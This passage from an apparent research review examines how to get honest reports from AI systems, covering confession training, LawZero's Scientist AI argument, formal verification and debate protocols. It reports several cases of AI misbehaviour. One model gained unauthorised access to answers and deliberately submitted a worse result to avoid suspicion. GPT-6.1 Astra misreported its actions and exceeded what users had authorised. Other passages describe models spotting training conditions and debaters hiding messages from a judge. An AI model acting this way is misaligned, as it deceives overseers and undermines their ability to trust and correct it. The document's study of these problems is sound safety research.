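The method's developers acknowledge other limits. The method reports misbehaviour but does not prevent it, the training was small in scale, and a model might answer every question honestly while leaving out problems that nobody asked about.

The separate reward removes the penalty for confessing, but only during training. Developers want confessions in order to find and correct misbehaviour, so a model that wanted to avoid correction would still have a reason not to confess. The same problem arises with the forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall, and the confession experiments don't show how a model with such a motive would behave.

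Even an honest model may describe its own tendencies inaccurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour in various situations with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. When the models instead chose which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. A model's answers about AI assistants in general predicted its behaviour better than its answers about itself. A confession has the advantage of describing something the model has just done, while the record is still available to it.

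### Deception in recent frontier models

Developers still find dishonest reporting in their most capable models. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." An auditor who looked only for unusually high scores would have missed this.

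In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. Without the results of those tests, we can't say how often it misreported its actions or how much worse it was.

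Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that the model had improved in another respect, being less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The late version of o3 faced a similar conflict when it had to break a promise to finish its work, but the public reports don't give the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's deception. They also don't mention whether its training rewarded honest confessions, so we can't tell from this case whether such rewards work.

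OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the deception, keep the same base model, and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026). If the retrained model reports its actions accurately, OpenAI will also need to test whether it still does so when it believes a false report would be rewarded more.

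## Can the training process itself be shown to yield an honest predictor?

To close the gap between the best possible reporter and the trained one, a developer would have to show which models a training process is likely to produce. The most developed attempt to do this is for *Scientist AI*, a design from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design's training process would be very unlikely to produce a system with dangerous hidden goals.

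The core of the design is the *Predictor*, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, releases or withholds each answer.

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic. An honest Predictor's answers depend on its data and prior assumptions, not on the effects of giving them. The standard is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same prior and all the data. The definition allows for mistakes caused by poor data or limited computing power. It also needs no theory of machine belief, because it doesn't compare the answers with the Predictor's own credences. But it leaves open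 whether the network has computed something its answers omit.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

Before training, a step called *contextualization* rewrites direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as factual statements. It rewrites all other text as a record of who said what, and when. For example, a page by the Flat Earth Society becomes the true statement that the society made a certain claim in 2025, which leaves open whether the claim itself is true.

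The Predictor must then consider the truth of each recorded claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Suppose a popular belief about nutrition has a prior probability of 10%, and authors who discuss it endorse it 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. After one author endorses it, its posterior probability is

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10.5%.

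The probability that the next author will endorse the nutrition claim is about 91%. A model that predicts text learns this probability, not the probability that the claim is true. The Predictor should be able to give either probability, depending on whether the question is about nutrition or about what people say.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting step but give no algorithm for it. A developer would have to decide what counts as a direct measurement across an enormous dataset, and a mistake could make a false claim look like a fact. The Predictor also can't start from an existing language model, so the developer would have to train it from scratch on rewritten data.

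### Training that ignores consequences

*Consequence-invariance* requires that no part of training reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. This is meant to remove the incentive to make forecasts come true, which LawZero compares to a footballer predicting his own team's loss and then playing badly. The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions by how well their published forecasts turned out.

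A counterfactual oracle works similarly, in that it is rewarded only for answers nobody reads. The Predictor instead learns from a dataset that is complete before anyone sees its answers. It can still forecast what would happen if an answer were released, and later events can be added to the dataset for a new training run.

In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate once published. The Predictor's training does not favor any of them. The scaffold chooses by a written rule that people can audit, and it could choose 10% because publishing that forecast makes a bank run least likely.

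Under the formal definition of consequence-invariance, training must treat a Predictor the same as its counterpart in which future events that are equally likely under the prior have been swapped. Suppose a number moves one step left or right each turn, and the Predictor's forecasts influence its direction. If left and right are interchangeable, a consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged. The formal property therefore protects only against outcomes that have equally likely alternatives, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many real harms have such alternatives.

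### The argument for accuracy

The training objective must be zero when the Predictor's answers match the posterior and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough computing power, training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. They prove that unjustified confidence then becomes rare. For example, if the Predictor answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, the gap is more than 5 percentage points. Such failures become rare because gaps of that size do. The Predictor may still give overconfident answers to unusual questions.

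The proof is only as useful as the posterior, which depends on further assumptions. The data must be informative, and the prior must include a correct model of the world. The phrase "x is true" must also keep its ordinary meaning when nobody has observed whether x is true.

Bengio and colleagues defend this last assumption by appealing to simplicity. A single fact about a chemical can explain both what many authors wrote about it in different languages and the results of experiments. If the Predictor gave "x is true" some other meaning, it would need a more complicated explanation of the same records.

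This argument is good where there are plenty of measurements, because facts cause measurements and opinions usually don't. It is weaker where the data are mostly opinions, because "x is true" could come to mean "a careful expert would conclude x", which explains the opinions well and matches the truth wherever people have checked. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions, but a Predictor that imitated a consistent expert might pass all of these tests.

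### The argument for safety

Training will stop before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also add a *guardrail* to deal with an imperfect Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%, but the scaffold withholds the answer because the Predictor also estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to harm.

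A Predictor could defeat the guardrail by understating the risk of harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The posterior determines this risk, so the definition excludes hazards that the data don't reveal.

Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

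ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

- ν_t(dangerous) is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after t steps of training, given the random choices made in setting up and training the network.
- R_shell comes from sorting untrained, randomly initialised networks into narrow bands with similar values of the training objective, or *loss*. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band.
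- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within any band.

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band can't exceed C_bad × R_shell at any step, so the average across bands can't either. It is harder to establish whether R_shell and C_bad are small.

Even if they are, the theorem limits only the probability of danger. A Predictor that misreported its credences about harmless subjects would not count as dangerous, so any guarantee of honesty on those subjects has to come from the accuracy argument.

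### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. The calculation only illustrates the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

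A more detailed version treats errors as directions in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose the errors of Predictors in a band point in random directions across 1,000 questions, of which 10 are critical for safety. On average, those 10 account for 1% of the total squared error, and the chance that they account for 5% or more is at most about one in a billion. There are models with nearly perfect scores that lie only on the few questions that matter most, but if this argument holds, they are a tiny minority of the models with the same score.

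The same parameters produce all of a real network's answers, so its errors are not random in this way. A single false assumption, such as that conversation can't harm a healthy person, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band encoded that assumption, about 1% of the band could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if a network can vary in harmful ways with little effect on its loss.

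They argue that C_bad should be small because nothing in training rewards harm. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, for example if they were easier for the optimiser to find. This is a serious concern because the video-game agent described earlier learned to run right although nobody rewarded that for its own sake. A simple goal that fits the training data might also be easy to find, and it could later lead the Predictor to make many coordinated errors.

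Researchers can't calculate either number directly. They could look for dangerous Predictors within a band. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but finding none would not prove it is small. Randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them would reveal little about the bands where training ends. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics might help.

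### What is proved and what is assumed

| Step in the argument | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Rewriting separates claims from facts | Requirement, with no algorithm |
| Only the posterior minimises the training objective | Requirement |
| "x is true" keeps its ordinary meaning | Assumption, with informal arguments |
| Training approaches the posterior | Assumption |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare | Proved from the previous assumption |
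| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumption |
| Danger is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved if a finite C_bad exists |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Informal and partly mathematical arguments |

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If training approaches the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the trained system's risk eventually falls within the chosen limit. The result does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early.

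### Objections and replies

One objection is that any capable system with a lasting goal, even the goal of predicting well, may seek resources or influence. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor trains on fixed data, so influencing the future can't improve its training score. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder to carry out. The researchers accept that a hidden goal-seeking process could arise inside the network, but cite the rarity argument as reason to think this is unlikely.

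Another objection is that a system that only predicts can't compete with one that searches, experiments and uses tools. Bengio and colleagues would give those jobs to the scaffold, whose instructions people can inspect. Their proof doesn't cover the safety of the larger system, deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says LawZero is now researching agents based on the design.

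The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the proposal neglects the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also questions the idea of a system that predicts the world but can't model itself. The 2026 design partly answers this second objection because the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own released answers. The first objection is harder to answer as long as the proof excludes agents that people might build with the Predictor. There appears to be no detailed published critique of the theorem itself.

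### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes Scientist AI as Bengio's way of letting people ask a model in plain language what it believes. In a 2026 paper, Friedl and colleagues proved that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest system. They say their results also cover Scientist AI, citing the 2025 version of the proposal. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and the 2026 Scientist AI paper, but the latter doesn't cite the theorem.

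The two results are compatible, because Bengio and colleagues claim only that a dangerous outcome is improbable. The theorem also assumes that an honest system and one that simulates its evaluators do equally well in training. That assumption fails if only the posterior minimises the Predictor's objective, because a simulator then has a higher loss wherever its answers differ from the posterior.

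However, the difficulty then lies in meeting the theorem's requirements. The data never show directly whether an unobservable statement is true, so a developer would have to build an objective that still penalises the simulator. If "x is true" had come to mean "an expert would conclude x", the posterior itself would give the expert's answer, and the simulator would have no loss. The theorem rules this out by assuming shared variables.

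Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their design, an Explainer proposes statements that might support an answer, and the Predictor gives each a probability. An auditor can read this reasoning, and inconsistent probabilities raise the loss. But the network may hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. Bengio and colleagues argue that safety doesn't require access to all of these beliefs, since a dangerous one would have to show up as coordinated errors about harm. That argument doesn't protect a user who wants an honest answer to a harmless but uncheckable question.

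### Experiments so far

LawZero appears to have published no experiment that trains or tests the Predictor. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

In an experimental paper listed by LawZero, researchers either switched off some of a language model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model processed one sentence. The models tested were ordinary ones with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Developers sometimes switch off activity in this way during training, so a model that behaves well only in training might use it as a sign that it is being trained. The paper doesn't test whether Scientist AI would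 avoid producing such models.

Bengio and colleagues suggest an easier first experiment: fine-tuning an existing language model on rewritten data with their objective. Researchers could then ask it whether a popular misconception is true and what most people say about it. Different answers would show that the model can separate the two questions, although a model that had already learned to imitate experts could also pass this test.

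## How do incentive guarantees compare with verification?

A developer who relies on an incentive guarantee has to assume that training produced a reporter close to the best possible one. Verification avoids this assumption by examining the trained system itself or one of its answers.

### The case for verification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss serious failures and a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The researchers compare AI to bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of engineering cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

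*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an alternative with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standard set of tests is level 2, a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof that people can read and check is level 10. The paper argues that strong guarantees need at least level 8. The experiments on calibration and honesty described earlier would rank near the bottom, since they cover only the questions the researchers asked.

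Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. A developer could let an untrusted AI search for the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid one.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects objections to this approach. One is that people can make mistakes in formal reasoning, so "provable safety" never means complete certainty. Another is that a proof applies to an algorithm as a logical structure, not to the physical machine that users depend on. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken some formally verified systems through the hardware they run on.

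Verification can also fail because its world model is wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof against crashes and unsafe operations. That proof relies on a known model of the machine, but AI systems act in surroundings that their designers only partly understand. A proof that a bank forecast is harmless would be worthless if its world model left out how depositors react to the forecast.

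### What a proof of honesty would need

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. For a language model, the developer has an exact description of the system, and the environment could be every text up to a certain length. The property is harder to specify. To prove that a model's reports match its credences, we would need a formula for computing the credence from the network and a question, and researchers have not agreed on one.

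A developer could still define the credence by a formula, such as the reading of a probe, and prove that the model's reports never differ from it by more than 0.05. But even a valid proof would not show that the reports are honest if the probe detects what an expert would say rather than what the model believes. And if the developer trained the model until the proof succeeded, training might change what the probe detects and leave the reports as dishonest as before.

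Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are hard to write, but reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective. For honesty, however, incentive design has an advantage because nobody has to specify where in the network to find the model's credence.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever print "2 + 2 = 5". We could take any program, hide its output, and add an instruction to print "2 + 2 = 5" when it finishes. The new program would print this exactly when the original finishes, so we could use the tool to find out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem therefore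 rules out a checker that correctly decides whether any given program is honest. It doesn't rule out a proof about one program, or a checker that sometimes gives no answer.

Rice's theorem does not rule out checking a neural network that performs a fixed number of calculations on inputs of limited length. In principle, we could try every input, but a text of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible versions, so this would take too much computation. An agent that can write to an external memory and run indefinitely is closer to the programs the theorem covers.

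*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that verification has another limit, which more computing power cannot remove. Any fixed and reliable proof system has a limited capacity for description, so some individual cases contain too much information for it to certify. Proofs about simpler cases are still possible, so developers could design systems with verification in mind.

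### Bounds on what a network can output

One way to prove something about every input in a range is to pass the whole range through the network. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2x − y must give a result between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for each layer gives limits on the final output.

The limits are always valid, but they can be much too wide. If one unit passes on x and another subtracts it, the true result is zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two units' inputs as independent, when both are the same x. These errors accumulate across a network's layers. More precise methods require more computation.

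A developer might use bounds to prove that a weather model's probabilities for rain and no rain always add up to 100%, or that a tiny change in a temperature reading never changes its forecast by more than 5 percentage points. A model that always reports a 50% chance of rain would satisfy both properties, whatever its internal estimate was.

Proofs that use more knowledge of a network's internals can be stronger. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes such work by Gross and colleagues, but notes that it did not yet scale to the problems in the paper's experiments.

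Verification may be more useful for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends it for the infrastructure that supports AI systems and expects AI coding agents to make it cheaper. This would help incentive schemes, which all depend on a scorer that the model can't tamper with. For a counterfactual oracle, for example, developers could verify the programs that draw erasure events, hide answers and compute scores, even if they could prove nothing about the oracle itself.

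### Answers that come with a proof

A user can also ask for a proof of each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model *self-proving* if it usually gives a correct answer and then convinces a verifier. The verifier is an efficient program that people have written and analysed in advance, and it may question the model over several rounds. It must have two properties:

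- **Completeness.** An honest prover can always convince it of the correct answer.
- **Soundness.** On any question, the probability that a prover convinces it of a wrong answer is at most some small number s.

Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A wrong answer has no proof of this form. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers.

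Soundness holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works, so it doesn't depend on whether the model optimises for a high score or detects that it is being tested. The guarantee about how often the model succeeds is weaker because it is an average over a stated range of questions. If the verifier accepts 95% of a model's answers and s, the maximum chance of accepting a wrong answer, is 1%, at least 94% of the answers are correct. On an unfamiliar question the model may fail to prove its answer, but the user will see that the verifier rejected it.

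Verification by proof works only for tasks with a mathematical definition of correctness. These include a very large class of computational problems, but not predicting whether a bank will survive the year. A proof also shows only that the answer is true, not that the model believes it.

Amit and colleagues also use the verifier's decision as a training reward. They describe the now common practice of training language models on automatically checkable answers as an implementation of their method. A sound verifier makes this reward hard to exploit. *Neural Interactive Proofs* instead studies verifiers that are trained models. Trained verifiers could handle tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but without a proof of soundness, a capable model might learn to fool them.

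### Proof that the developer used the stated objective

An incentive theorem applies to a model only if the developer trained it on the proper score. A company could say that it uses the Brier score and secretly add a bonus for favourable reports about its own products.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) deals with a simpler type of algorithm, which learns from approximate averages over the data. The certificate records those averages. A checker reruns the algorithm with the recorded averages and checks that they match the data closely enough and lead to the claimed result.

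*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes a protocol that checks a trained predictor rather than how it was trained. An untrusted prover can show that the predictor's error is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible in its class. This guarantee is close to what an incentive theorem requires, but a nearly optimal model can still misreport on the few questions that matter most.

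For a large neural network, a developer could save the data, the code and many intermediate versions of the model, then let an auditor rerun randomly chosen stretches of training. If the developer had tampered with 5% of the stretches, rerunning 100 would expose at least one with a probability of 99.4%. The probability would fall to about 1% if the developer had tampered with only one stretch in 10,000. Even a perfect record would show only what the reward was, not what the model learned to pursue. The video-game agent learned to run right even though it was trained on exactly the objective its developers intended.

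### The guarantees side by side

| | Incentive guarantee from a proper score | Proof about a trained network | Answer with a checkable proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Honest reports have the best expected score | Outputs have a stated property | The answer is correct, except with a small probability |
| For which inputs | Questions that may be scored | Every input in a stated range | Any question for which a sound verifier exists |
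| Main assumptions | The model maximises its score, and its report doesn't affect the outcome | The property is the right one, and the models of the network and its surroundings are accurate | The verifier is sound and runs correctly |
| Main cost | Finding out outcomes | Computation, which grows quickly with the network | Writing the verifier and training the model to produce proofs |
| If an assumption fails | Dishonest reports may score better, often with no visible sign | The proof is valid but about the wrong property or the wrong world | Wrong answers may pass |

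Only the incentive guarantee is about honesty, and it also depends the most on the model's goals. Developers can combine the approaches by checking some answers or steps and using rewards to influence the rest.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a reporter gains 1 point by lying. If an auditor checks a random share of reports and penalises every lie found, honesty pays when

audit rate × penalty > gain from lying.

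With an audit rate of 2%, the penalty must exceed 50 points. If the largest possible penalty is 10 points, the auditor must check more than 10% of the reports.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose an auditor detects 90% of the lies in the reports it checks but wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. If it audits 2% of reports, lying raises the chance of a penalty by 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 62.5 points to deter a lie that gains one point. At that level, honest reporters lose an average of 0.125 points per report. An auditor who only compares statements with the facts will often flag honest reports, because a sincere error looks the same as a lie. For probability reports, the auditor can avoid this problem by applying a proper scoring rule to 2% of the reports and multiplying those scores by 50, which gives the same expected score as checking every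 report.

Rare checks during training may miss a lie that the model seldom tells, and a counterfactual oracle's erasures have the same problem. After training ends, a penalty can deter a model only if the penalty matters to the model's goals.

Random checks are even less effective when a long argument contains a single error. If a claim depends on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, the argument has a million basic steps. A judge who checks one at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error.

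### Letting an opponent choose what to check

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and the winner earns the reward. Each system has an incentive to point out the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to search for them.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that the judge may need to check only a small part of an argument. In the simplest version, one model writes out every step of its reasoning, its opponent points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

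People don't always agree, so in a fuller version the model gives the probability that a person would accept each of its judgements. Suppose it is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the method. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study. The model wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and the opponent wins otherwise.

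The theorem assumes that a careful person could check every step of the written argument and that both models can predict human judgements accurately. It also assumes that if the probabilities of all the individual judgements shift by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than K points, for some fixed K. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of K, and even when K is 1, the published protocol would need about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. A practical version would need a proof that works with fewer judgements, or would have to do without a proof.

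Even if all these assumptions hold, debate rewards a model for matching human judgement. If most raters share a misconception, even a model with the correct answer has to predict the misconception to win, as a human simulator would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle judges who are wrong about some questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses the checks for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. Adding reviewers helps only if their mistakes differ. If each of five reviewers accepts a false claim 20% of the time, all five will accept it only 0.03% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if the same argument fools them all.

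### Errors that neither side can find

Writing out a complete argument can take a great deal of work. In *recursive debate*, one model instead divides its claim into a few subclaims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim the judge can check.

A dishonest model can win a debate by hiding an error where neither side can find it. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows both models that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take more time than either has. The dishonest model divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. One of these subclaims must be false, but the opponent can only guess which, so it will probably lose. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arose spontaneously in earlier debate experiments.

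Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's job:

1. A *prover* divides its claim into subclaims.
2. An *estimator* states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. The prover gains when it is right about the direction of the estimator's errors, and human judgement settles the last round.

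If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If a human judged that subclaim immediately, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 otherwise, for an average of zero. The estimator can therefore keep the prover from profiting on average by reporting its uncertainty, without having to find the error.

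The paper proves that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the reward for wrong answers close to zero without using much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also earn a guaranteed reward if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A proof that fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong has ρ = 100.

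The protocol may reject a correct argument that depends on many exact steps, but it can save a great deal of work on stable arguments. With ten subclaims at each of six levels, random checking would need about a million debates to catch a single error. If ρ is 2, the new protocol needs on the order of 2^6, or 64, debates to give a useful training signal. But the limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the theorem is more practical when each claim has only a few subclaims.

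A developer can also use the rewards to check training. In the same example, an honest prover can earn at least 1/2^7, or about 0.0078, on average. If a trained prover averages 0.0075 against an estimator that keeps other gains below 0.0001, it must be answering at least 94% of questions correctly. This check doesn't require an answer key, but the developer has to trust that the estimator is good enough. The guarantee also holds only on average, since the judge can still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

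Three of the paper's co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. This supports the sceptics' point that people make mistakes in proofs, which applies to incentive theorems as much as to verification. For the 2023 protocol, the researchers had reduced this risk by writing a version of their main theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

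*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes an interactive proof with a single prover for tasks that rely on human judgement, which would remove the need for an opponent.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Most debate experiments have used language models as both the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets, but these results don't show whether the debaters reported what they believed. The paper on prover-estimator debate contains no experiments and leaves open how best to train language models on the protocol.

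A debater can also mislead the judge while defending a correct answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the debater may be able to choose which accurate claims to present, how to frame them, and in what order. They analyse a precise version of this problem in the 2023 protocol, which tolerates small errors in the debater's probabilities. The debater can therefore shift each probability slightly to convey information about an unrelated question and still win. Each round conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

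Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This requires more work from the judge and makes this strategy harder to use, but it wouldn't stop a debater from leaving out an inconvenient fact.
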